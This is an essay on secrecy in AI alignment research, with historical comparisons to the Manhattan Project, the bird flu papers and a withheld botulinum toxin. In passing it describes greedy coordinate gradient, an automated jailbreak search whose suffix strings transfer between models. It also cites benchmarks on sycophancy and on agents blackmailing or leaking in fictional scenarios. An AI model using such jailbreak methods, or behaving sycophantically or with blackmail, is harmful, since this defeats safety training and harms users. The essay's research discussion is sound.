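Dividing information more finely takes more administrative work, because somebody has to decide who needs each part and keep the access lists up to date. Conjecture avoided much of this work by sealing off whole projects. OpenAI had far more staff and money, so it could handle the extra administration more easily. A small alignment group may have to seal off whole projects too, and lose more collaboration as a result.

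The press accounts describe OpenAI's staff in general, so they do not show how the system affected alignment researchers. It may have affected them more than most staff, because an engineer may spend a year on one project, while someone studying whether models deceive their users would ideally test every important model the company is developing and may need clearance for each.

### What outside researchers cannot see

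Researchers outside the companies usually can't ask for clearance at all. In January 2023, Leventov argued in *Has private AGI research made independent safety research...* that most of what they could safely do without access to private research was ineffective. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) If companies don't publish new designs or the results of training larger models, outsiders will study outdated systems, and what they learn may not apply to the newest ones. They may also spend months on something that a company has already done in private.

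His argument applies most clearly to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. One reply was that researchers can still learn a lot from toy models, tiny networks built to display a single phenomenon. One open question was how models balance the number of things they represent against the interference between them. Suppose a network has only two dimensions for representing concepts. Two concepts fit at right angles, so neither affects the other. To fit a third, the network can space all three 120 degrees apart, but activating one then lowers the reading for each of the others by half the strength of that activation. An outsider can study this trade-off on a laptop, and it may well apply to large models too.

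The reply's claim was only that some lessons from some toy models would generalise. That is enough to refute the idea that outsiders can do nothing useful, but it doesn't help much with behaviour that appears only in large models. A network with two dimensions cannot plan a deception, for example, so anyone who wants to know whether a company's newest model plans deceptions needs access to that model or a very similar one.

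Studying older models is also partly unavoidable. Suppose companies finish a new generation of models every six months, and outsiders get each one six months after the companies' own researchers do. If a study takes six months, then when it ends, an insider's findings will be one generation out of date and an outsider's will be two. Secrecy therefore adds to the delay but is not its only cause. If the insider's employer does not publish the study, the outsider's older findings are the only ones the rest of the field can use.

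Repeating hidden work can still help the field. A company may find a flaw in a common safety method and tell nobody. If an outsider spends six months finding the same flaw and publishes it, everyone else can stop relying on the method. The outsider could have spent those six months on something new if the company had been open. The loss is greater when only somebody with access to the company's model could have found the flaw.

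More safety research has moved inside the companies since Leventov wrote, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. This is partly because of cost. Less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could train a language model with a handful of specialised chips, but the best models now require far more computing power. Even if every company published its methods, most outsiders could not afford to reproduce its largest models. The companies would also need to share the models, or at least let outsiders run experiments on them.

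Companies have disclosed some of what outsiders need. In August 2025, Fortune reported on an open model from OpenAI. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings and retrain it, which they can't do by sending questions to a website. Such access weakens the claim that outsiders are stuck with outdated models, though the leading companies' most advanced models have mostly remained closed. Earlier that year, Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared weeks after the model's release, and Fortune called it "meager" in a headline.

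*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes new failures that appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and that existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used what it learned to build new tests. The post shows that companies do not hide every unflattering safety finding. It also supports part of Leventov's argument, because outsiders did not have the model and so could not have found the failures themselves.

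One disclosure of this kind does not show how many similar findings a company keeps to itself. The complaints from DeepMind suggest that commercial pressure affects what companies disclose. There is a weaker hint of this at OpenAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) reports that the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025, complained in a farewell message of growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company. He worked on economics rather than alignment, but evidence that a model is unsafe could create the same tension.

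If companies publish reassuring results more readily than worrying ones, outsiders are misled as well as uninformed. Suppose a safety method passes six of a company's ten tests and fails four. If the company publishes every pass but only one failure, outsiders see a success rate of six in seven, or 86%, when the true rate is 60%. They may then build on a method they should replace. Withholding results would do less harm if the company withheld passes and failures equally often.

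### Why the size of the loss remains unknown

In these cases, secrecy has made it harder for donors to judge MIRI's work and, reportedly, for staff to collaborate at OpenAI and to publish at DeepMind. It has also kept outside researchers from models and findings they could have used. The evidence, which includes forecasts from MIRI and Conjecture and complaints from the companies' staff, doesn't show how many months alignment research has lost. Calculating that would require knowing how fast the same people would have worked in the open.

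The available accounts also leave out projects that outsiders never thought of starting. No one can identify a theft that OpenAI's restrictions prevented, or an idea that a MIRI researcher felt free to pursue only because the work would stay private.

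## Does publishing alignment research speed up dangerous AI?

Researchers who fear harm may still accept secrecy, however much it slows alignment research, if publishing a finding would bring dangerous AI forward by more months (*c*) than it would bring forward good enough alignment methods (*a*). We have only rough guesses of *c*, not direct measurements. But people have argued at length about who uses alignment research, and a few findings have a long enough history to examine.

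### The case for withholding nearly everything

MIRI feared that its insights might aid capabilities research. Another alignment researcher went much further and argued that practically every idea about AI could do harm if it spread. On this view, researchers should discuss such ideas only in private, with people they trust.

The argument is that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, with far more money and computing power, so most of those who can exploit a public finding will use it to build stronger systems. Building a superintelligent AI of any kind is also easier than building a safe one, so the same insight could complete somebody's capabilities project and leave most of the alignment problem unsolved. A developer who gets an alignment method slightly wrong may also end up with a system that is powerful but not aligned. The researcher was most suspicious of techniques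 that make AI more helpful or easier to understand, because they are useful to every developer, careful or not.

The researcher also thought that alignment gains more from extra time because it involves more steps that have to happen in sequence. Even a small contribution to capabilities makes things worse, and repeating a public idea can do harm by drawing attention to it.

The position was less absolute in practice. The researcher made an exception for most work on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to instil them, and later described the aim as getting people to weigh the harm before publishing. The proposal also had a gap, because no infrastructure existed for sharing findings privately. The researcher conceded this and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves.

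### Why other alignment researchers disagree

One reply is that the same imbalance in numbers supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers by ten to one, and researchers in both groups are equally able. If every alignment researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would speed up by only about 10%. If they stopped publishing instead, alignment research might slow by half.

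To put that in months, suppose that powerful AI is 60 months away and that alignment would also take 60 months with open publication. Suppose too that published alignment findings help capabilities as much as full-time capabilities work would, which is surely too pessimistic. Ending publication would then delay powerful AI by six months, but if it halved the pace of alignment research, it would delay alignment by 60 months. Under these assumptions, secrecy helps only if it slows alignment research by less than about 9%.

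The 50% slowdown is a guess. In genetics, Celera's contracts cut follow-on research by 20–30%, but a whole field slows by less if only some of its findings are secret. The calculation also treats all researchers as interchangeable, but one alignment finding might help capabilities more than years of ordinary capabilities work.

Other replies questioned whether that happens often. They argued that ideas for improving AI are plentiful but most fail, and the hard part is knowing which ones work. Capabilities researchers tend to ignore an idea unless it comes with experiments or the endorsement of somebody they respect. A researcher who has run those experiments has usually noticed by then that the work is about capabilities. On this account, a tested trick for faster training deserves more caution than an untested remark in an alignment paper, which is fairly harmless.

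Secrecy would also deprive alignment researchers of outside criticism, which they may need more than capabilities researchers do. Capabilities researchers can measure whether a new training trick lowers a model's prediction error, but there is no comparable score for a theory of how a future AI might deceive its developers.

Much of the disagreement is about whether current alignment research is useful. If it contributes almost nothing to the safety of very powerful AI, *a* is close to zero and even a tiny *c* is reason enough to withhold it. Several critics said they might agree with the argument for secrecy if they thought so poorly of the field, but they have a higher opinion of it, and the argument did little to change that.

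A finding could also do harm without containing anything useful for capabilities. Suppose a method solves half the alignment problem, and several companies mistake it for a complete solution. They may then build a dangerous system sooner. The usual answer is to publish the method along with its flaws, but that won't help if the companies don't believe the flaws are real. The mistake matters less if they would have gone ahead without any solution.

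### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that a second model predicts people will rate highly. Researchers concerned with alignment did much of the early work, and OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

Paul Christiano, who led some of that work at OpenAI, still stands behind it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argues that researchers had to get a simple method working before they could study how it fails, and that many proposals more ambitious than RLHF use the same ingredients. He also argues that companies would have adopted something similar anyway once it became commercially important. He worries that holding AI back by keeping it unhelpful would lead people to underestimate it, making later progress more abrupt. He guesses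 that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

One critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, thought RLHF largely explained the success of ChatGPT, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT advanced capabilities about as much as another $10 billion of investment would have. The critic also argued that between the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, the only capabilities-focused laboratory besides OpenAI to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. If this is right, it is evidence against the claim that everyone was about to use RLHF.

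Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same result by training the model to imitate good conversations. Two similar models that OpenAI had released a few months apart offer a partial test, since one was trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, though their training data may also have differed. The critic pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which outsiders guessed had not used RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly.

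Christiano and the critic turned out to disagree less once they gave numbers. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies a *c* of at least four to eight weeks.

The benefit is no easier to estimate. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up techniques he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well on the models of the time, and that he had misjudged how large the models needed to be by about a factor of 100. He thinks the best argument that the work had little impact is that alignment researchers could have waited for somebody else to do it. If they could have, both *a* and *c* are small, and their difference could be positive or negative.

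Most of this argument concerns whether the research should have happened, not whether OpenAI should have published it. Hiding the method from outsiders would not have stopped OpenAI from building ChatGPT. Secrecy might have slowed OpenAI's rivals, but it would also have kept the method from alignment researchers elsewhere. Withholding papers does little about *c* when the organisation withholding them also builds the most capable models.

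### Interpretability and new model designs

Interpretability raises a similar worry, because people who understand how a model works may be able to build a better one. At least one such influence is documented. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are parts of a Transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will come next as did before. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears.

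Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used a small artificial task modelled on induction heads to find out why state-space models, which need less computing power than Transformers, were worse at language. They found that these models struggled to recall earlier words and compare them, and designed a network called H3 to fix this. In 2023, Poli and colleagues also credited interpretability research with inspiring some of the tasks they used to develop another network, Hyena. They reported that Hyena matched a Transformer on passages of moderate length while using about 20% less computing power for training.

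These papers show that interpretability has contributed something to capabilities, but they probably didn't depend on it very much. Interpretability supplied a test for the new designs, which came from existing work on state-space models and other substitutes for the Transformer that need less compute. The H3 team also used a second recall task that exposes much the same weakness, and machine-learning researchers had introduced that task years before anyone described induction heads. Without the interpretability work, the team would probably have had a slightly poorer set of tests. Citations alone can't show how long researchers would have taken without the work they cite.

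### How closely safety scores follow capability

Counting citations doesn't show whether some research presented as safety is really capabilities research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

They ran 26 chat models through a dozen capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine the results into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that a higher number meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

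| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
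| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Weapons knowledge (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. TruthfulQA therefore correlates more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks typically do with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, so a company can train a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety.

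They also found that intuitively plausible arguments about which areas of safety are separate from capability were often wrong. This matters for secrecy because MIRI's and Conjecture's policies both rely on people judging which findings could aid capabilities, and those people may be poor judges.

The correlations are weaker evidence about *c*. More capable models tend to score higher on TruthfulQA, but a new technique for raising that score would not necessarily make a model more capable. Companies with the most money may also build the most capable models and do the most safety training, which would produce a correlation even if the two kinds of work had nothing in common. Applying a safety technique to one model and measuring its capability before and after would be more informative. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have often drifted away from comparisons that control for capability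 in this way.

Later studies suggest that the answer depends heavily on the benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. But it measured capability by the public's ratings of chatbots on LMArena, which Ren and colleagues had treated as a measure of alignment, so researchers evidently disagree about what those ratings measure.

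In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests tended to do better at retail tasks (correlation 0.60). They also tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, but that correlation shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when the group was expanded from 21 models to 40. Wang and colleagues call their work exploratory, and the change is a reason not to read much into results from a few dozen models, including the 26 in the earlier study.

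The broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning alone could raise its score.

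An alignment paper that reports a higher score on such a test may therefore describe a general improvement in reasoning, which would mean a large *c* and a small *a*. A paper about sycophancy is less likely to describe a general improvement, because general improvements in models have tended to make sycophancy worse.

### How long would a secret last?

Withholding a finding delays capabilities research only until somebody else discovers it, steals it or hears about it. If each group working on a problem has a 2% chance of finding a certain trick in any month, two groups will take about 25 months on average before one of them finds it. With ten groups, the average is between five and six months.

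Many well-funded researchers are already looking for findings that improve capabilities, so they are the people most likely to rediscover one that is kept secret. Few people are looking for the same finding's uses in alignment. Secrecy may therefore delay capabilities research by a few months and alignment research by years. The exception is a deep idea outside the directions capabilities researchers are pursuing, which is the kind MIRI hoped to find.

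In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the largest version for fear of misuse. That August, two computer science graduates from Brown University released their own version of about the same size, trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had already published the method, so the six-month gap doesn't show how long it would take to reproduce a withheld idea.

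OpenAI revealed much less about o1, the reasoning model it previewed in September 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable open model, R1, and described its training method. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, this was partly copying, but a competitor still produced a comparable model despite OpenAI's secrecy.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. That is only a rough guide to how long a secret lasts, and a secret could last much longer. The estimate compares the performance of whole models, and a developer can match a rival's score with a different method or more computing power without learning the rival's technique. It also counts from a model's release, though the company's researchers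 may have made the crucial discovery a year earlier.

It could also be shorter-lived. A rival company with closed models may rediscover a finding well before any open developer does, and employees who change jobs can take it with them the same week. Releasing a product also shows competitors what is possible and lets them train on its answers. An alignment group that releases no product doesn't give away this information, so its secrets may last longer than a company's.

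### Who gains more from publication

In a 2020 paper, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe considered the related question of whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent misuse. They ask whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway and could apply it. Defenders also need the resources to look for a solution, a solution has to exist, and it has to reach everyone who is vulnerable.

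In computer security, disclosure is often the better choice, because a company can write a patch and send it to its users. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same about AI. If a model can write convincing lies, for example, a software patch can't make people harder to fool.

The framework is about deliberate misuse, but it adapts fairly easily to the fear of speeding up capabilities. The "attackers" are then capabilities researchers, who may mean no harm, and the "defenders" are alignment researchers. The most worrying question becomes the one about ability to apply the knowledge, since a company with thousands of chips can try out a training method that a university lacks the computing power to test. The company's advantage mostly disappears for a finding that needs little computing power, such as a flaw in a widely used safety test.

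Ren and colleagues included greedy coordinate gradient in their tests. This method automatically searches for a string of text that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The method reveals a serious weakness in safety training but very little about how to build a more capable model, so *c* is probably close to zero.

Misuse is the larger danger. Attackers could find other jailbreaks without the paper, but the method saves them work, and strings developed on one model can also work on others. Defenders learn that safety training fails against an automated search. Waiting for better models would not have solved this problem, because more capable models were no better at resisting the search in the 2024 tests (the correlation was −0.28), so defenders need to know about it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a defence, perhaps a partial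 one, for every user at once, but nobody can do that for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

On balance, the framework supports publishing this finding after privately warning the affected companies and giving them a fixed period to respond. If the finding were kept secret permanently, attackers could still discover the weakness themselves, and most researchers who could work on a fix would not know one was needed.

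## How well have other fields shared secrets within a restricted circle?

Warning a few companies about a flaw before publishing it creates a restricted circle that lasts for weeks or months. An alignment finding that also advances capabilities might have to stay inside a circle for years, and the circle would then have to serve most of the purposes of open publication. Members would need to hear of the finding soon enough to use it, some would need to be able to find its errors and build on it, and none could pass it on to outsiders. Nuclear physicists, biologists and intelligence agencies have all tried to share secrets this way.

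### The Manhattan Project

The project that built the first atomic bombs employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each of them to know only what their own job required. Most built or operated factories, which they could do without knowing what the factories were for. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) points out that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of many components.

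Groves relaxed the rule at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists there should be able to discuss almost anything with one another, and at a weekly colloquium they heard about progress and unsolved problems across the laboratory. In return, they accepted isolation from everyone else. They lived on a guarded site, and censors read their letters. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who came and went as a consultant, was one of very few exceptions.

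Several participants thought that compartmentalisation elsewhere in the project had wasted time. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, claimed after the war that it had delayed the bomb by about 18 months. He said that the relevant facts were in separate compartments, so scientists failed to realise they could produce enough of the right kind of uranium. Szilard accepted some secrecy, and had earlier persuaded other physicists to postpone publishing their uranium research. But he had reason to resent Groves, who had him watched. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, security officials suggested in June 1943 that the surveillance end because they had found nothing, but Groves refused. Szilard's estimate of 18 months can't be checked, because there was no equivalent project without compartments to compare against.

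Richard Feynman gave a smaller but more concrete example from Los Alamos, where he took over a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines. The army hadn't told them what the calculations were for, and they had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, the soldiers began working at night and inventing better procedures. They solved nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman told this story three decades later, and the group had also gained a new leader and some practice, so secrecy probably accounts for only part of the difference. Still, the story suggests that an open colloquium for scientists can leave out other people who would work better if they knew more.

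Compartments also hid a safety problem. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, staff were storing uranium in solution without knowing that water greatly reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed, and the army had to let physicists explain the danger to the staff. The staff could not have asked for this information because they didn't know it existed.

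The secrecy around the American and British atomic projects seems to have worked against Germany, whose leading physicists were astonished by the news of Hiroshima, but it failed against the Soviet Union. Ord (2022), in a history of the wartime atomic programmes, describes Soviet spying as a dramatic success. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with a British team, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied that design. Even before the spies delivered much, Soviet physicists had noticed that prominent scientists' names had disappeared from the journals and guessed that an American project existed.

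Fuchs could have leaked the plutonium bomb's design even without the colloquium, because he worked on the bomb himself and would have known the design under strict compartmentalisation too. Compartmentalised sites also had spies. George Koval, who passed information to the Soviet Union from Oak Ridge and later from a plant in Ohio, monitored radiation, a job that took him into many buildings. An alignment researcher with clearance for all of a company's models would pose a similar risk.

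In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023), Diana Hollis, who heads the lab's classification office, attributes the Manhattan Project's success to its "true classification culture." But the project's fastest scientific work took place in the part where Groves had allowed the most discussion, so its success is better evidence for letting people inside a closed group talk freely than for secrecy between colleagues.

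### Classified journals and conferences

After the Second World War, the US national laboratories tried to give secret research the institutions of ordinary science. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes a "classified community" with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. A physicist could present a result for criticism by cleared colleagues from several laboratories without disclosing it to the public. The scientists accepted secrecy as a practical and patriotic adjustment to the Cold War.

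A restricted circle can become very large. In *Removing Knowledge*, Galison estimates that the classified literature is at least as large as the open literature and probably much larger, though he concedes that nobody has a good idea how many classified documents there are. This volume shows that a government can keep a large research community working on classified material for decades, though not that the
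 system produced good science.

Scientists also helped decide what could leave the circle. *Secret science* (Manley, 1950) describes them as the referees between security and openness in the atomic energy programme. They could judge a paper's importance better than a security officer could, but the process was so slow that Manley addressed his article to those waiting helplessly for a decision on their papers.

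A secret conference prevents duplicated work only among those who attend. In the 1950s, American laboratories working on nuclear fusion compared results at classified meetings, while Britain and the Soviet Union ran separate secret programmes. When the three countries released most of this work in 1958, they found that they had pursued several of the same designs. AI companies could also duplicate each other's work if each shared its alignment findings with its own evaluators but not with other companies.

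People with clearance could catch mistakes in classified research, as they did with an X-ray laser called Excalibur. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested the laser underground in December 1983 (Hoke, *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath*). Physicists at Los Alamos, who were cleared to see the results, later argued that the detectors had exaggerated the laser's brightness. By then Edward Teller, Livermore's co-founder, had given the White House a very optimistic account, and physicists without clearance could not dispute it in detail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* lists bad decisions of this type among the disadvantages of classification, because secrecy can keep relevant facts from the people deciding. Technical review within a restricted circle is therefore not enough if the reviewers' criticisms don't reach the people who act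 on the findings.

Many cleared scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, also described themselves as cut off from mainstream research, according to interviews published by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. Some academics refused to send them drafts of papers. Most of those interviewed regretted that their secret work had done nothing to advance their disciplines. The group is a critic of the laboratories, but the regret is easy to believe because most physicists could not read the work.

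### The bird flu papers

The national laboratories had years to build their system, but in 2011 biologists and officials tried to design a restricted circle for two papers that were already close to publication.

The papers described how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60% of people known to have caught it had died. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. On 12 October, copies began reaching members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse. The members had instructions to protect the papers and destroy them after review.

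According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the board spent five and a half weeks on the question, including more than 24 hours of conference calls. It then recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle, if the government created a way for people with a genuine need to get the full papers.

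No system existed for sharing the details only with vetted researchers. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) lists what one would have required: an organisation to store the details and vet current and future researchers, penalties for readers who passed the details on in conversation or in later papers that built on them, and a lawful way to send material across borders.

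In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of the two H5N1 papers under tight security. The group included the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. Its report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), concluded that redaction was not viable for these papers. The group saw no quick way to send the details to laboratories worldwide and keep them confidential. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the redacted details because the methods were not new.

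The law was another obstacle. Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health, told the board in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. Gottron and Shea explain that American export controls exempt fundamental research only if researchers can publish it without a security review. If the government makes a review a condition of funding, the exemption no longer applies, and a professor may need a licence to explain the work to a foreign student in her own laboratory.

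Redaction also threatened the supply of virus samples. Countries where bird flu was circulating had recently agreed to share samples in return for a share of the benefits. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where the virus had ruined poultry farmers, could reasonably see redaction as an attempt to withhold the results from them. If they had stopped sending samples in response, scientists would have found it harder to detect a dangerous strain in nature.

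With selective access ruled out, the board had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. On 30 March it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's. The papers came out in May and June, six to nine months after the board began its review.

Widening the group of readers seems to have improved the group's understanding. In Geneva, the researchers explained that the modified viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which some people had not realised. But the dissenters on the board thought that Fouchier's viruses were probably as dangerous as the original strain and that his paper could enable misuse in the near term. One of them complained in a letter that the speakers at the March meeting had been chosen to favour publication. The letter leaked to *Science* and *Nature* within days.

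Few of those involved concluded that selective sharing was a bad idea. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) called for a secure way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate need, even though it recommended publishing these two papers. *Science* supported an international system, while *Nature* decided not to consider limiting a paper to chosen readers in future. Because nobody ever set up a restricted circle, the case offers little evidence of how well one would have worked, but it does show how hard it is to create one after a finding exists.

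An alignment researcher with a hazardous finding faces much the same difficulty today, except that a company can share its own findings under contract. Here too, readers may be able to reconstruct what was withheld, so a paper on a new training method may still be an idea hazard even with the recipe removed.

### A toxin that other laboratories could not examine

A circle can also fail because the person guarding the secret admits almost nobody. In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported a new botulinum toxin from a sick baby's sample. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and the available antitoxins did not seem to work against this one. Arnon's group named it type H, the first new type in more than 40 years, and left its genetic sequence out of the papers. According to Scientific American, the journal planned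 to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

The journal's editors expected reputable scientists to get the withheld information. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) found that this had not happened. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011, so it could test existing treatments, and received it in January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, wanted at least part of the sequence to improve diagnostic tests. By his account, Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, also failed to get access and complained that nobody could judge whether the toxin was really new.

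Arnon's team deleted emails that might contain sensitive details and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. The health department told reporters that it had withheld the sequence on federal advice, but later admitted that this was untrue. Federal officials had asked for the strain, not for the sequence to be withheld.

Soon after other laboratories received the strain, they found that the original claim was partly wrong. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that by December 2014, CDC scientists had shown in mice that the antitoxin in the national stockpile gave protection. The CDC had waited at least two years for the strain, but answered its main question less than a year after receiving it. The toxin turned out to be a hybrid, with parts resembling the known types A and F. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service,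 reported in June 2015 that the California group had used an older antitoxin. The CDC study's first author guessed that it might have been weaker than the newer one.

The sequence stopped being secret before that study came out. Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues published the genome in December 2014, in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*. Most of them worked for the US Food and Drug Administration, which knew of the CDC's results, and Rummel was a co-author. They had to determine the sequence again, although Arnon's group already had it.

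Outsiders corrected the original claim that existing treatment would fail, but later work supported a narrower concern about how much treatment a patient needs. Pellett, Tepp and colleagues (2016), in *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*, purified the toxin and confirmed that available antitoxins neutralise it. Fan, Barash, Arnon and colleagues (2019), in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, noted that neutralising it takes about 500 times as much of the stockpiled antitoxin as neutralising the standard type A toxin, so one vial might not be enough for some patients. Scientists still disagree about the toxin's name, and Dover, Barash and colleagues (2021), in *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh*, still called it type H. Doctors could have known years earlier both that the antitoxin works and that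 it takes far more of it if the CDC had received the strain when it asked.

Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, approved of publishing the warning without the sequence but objected to how few researchers could get the details. CIDRAP quotes him proposing that a third party with no stake in the research handle such data, or that an expiry clause force its eventual release. Keim thought it unethical to hold up competitors for personal or commercial reasons when public health was at stake. He did not accuse Arnon of this, but anyone who controls access to their own discovery has a conflict of interest. An AI company that decides which evaluators may study its model has the same conflict, with much more money involved.

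### Tiered access to AI-designed toxins

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper under an arrangement close to the one Keim had proposed. Researchers led by Microsoft had used AI to redesign known toxins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar while the proteins might still work. The software that companies making DNA to order use to check for dangerous requests missed many of the redesigned versions. Before publishing, the researchers told the screening companies and worked with them on a patch. The patched software still missed about 3% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

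*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, then arranged for a nonprofit to decide case by case which level of access each applicant would get. The Tech reports that *Science* had never used such a system.

The nonprofit is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The system sorts the material by hazard, and successful applicants sign an agreement before receiving any. The system also provides for releasing the material if the danger passes, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

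This arrangement solves several of the problems that defeated the bird flu plan. An organisation now exists to store the data and vet readers, Microsoft has paid for this in advance, and the gatekeeper did not make the discovery. How much of the benefit of openness it keeps depends on who applies, how long they wait and how many get the data. IBBIS does not appear to have published figures on requests, approvals or waiting times, and such figures would not count people who saw the form and gave up.

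The application form could exclude useful people. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, recommends stricter access for riskier tools but also wants security balanced against fairness to users. In alignment, requiring applicants to belong to an institution would shut out independent researchers, who do some of the work. Requiring them to state an intended use is a subtler problem, since people often discover what they can do with data only after looking at it.

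### Intelligence agencies after 2001

American intelligence agencies had the opposite problem from IBBIS. They had cleared huge numbers of people, who often could not see one another's findings. The CIA learned in early 2000 that a future 11 September hijacker had a US visa, but the FBI did not begin looking for him until late August 2001. In 2004, the commission that investigated the attacks urged the agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share".

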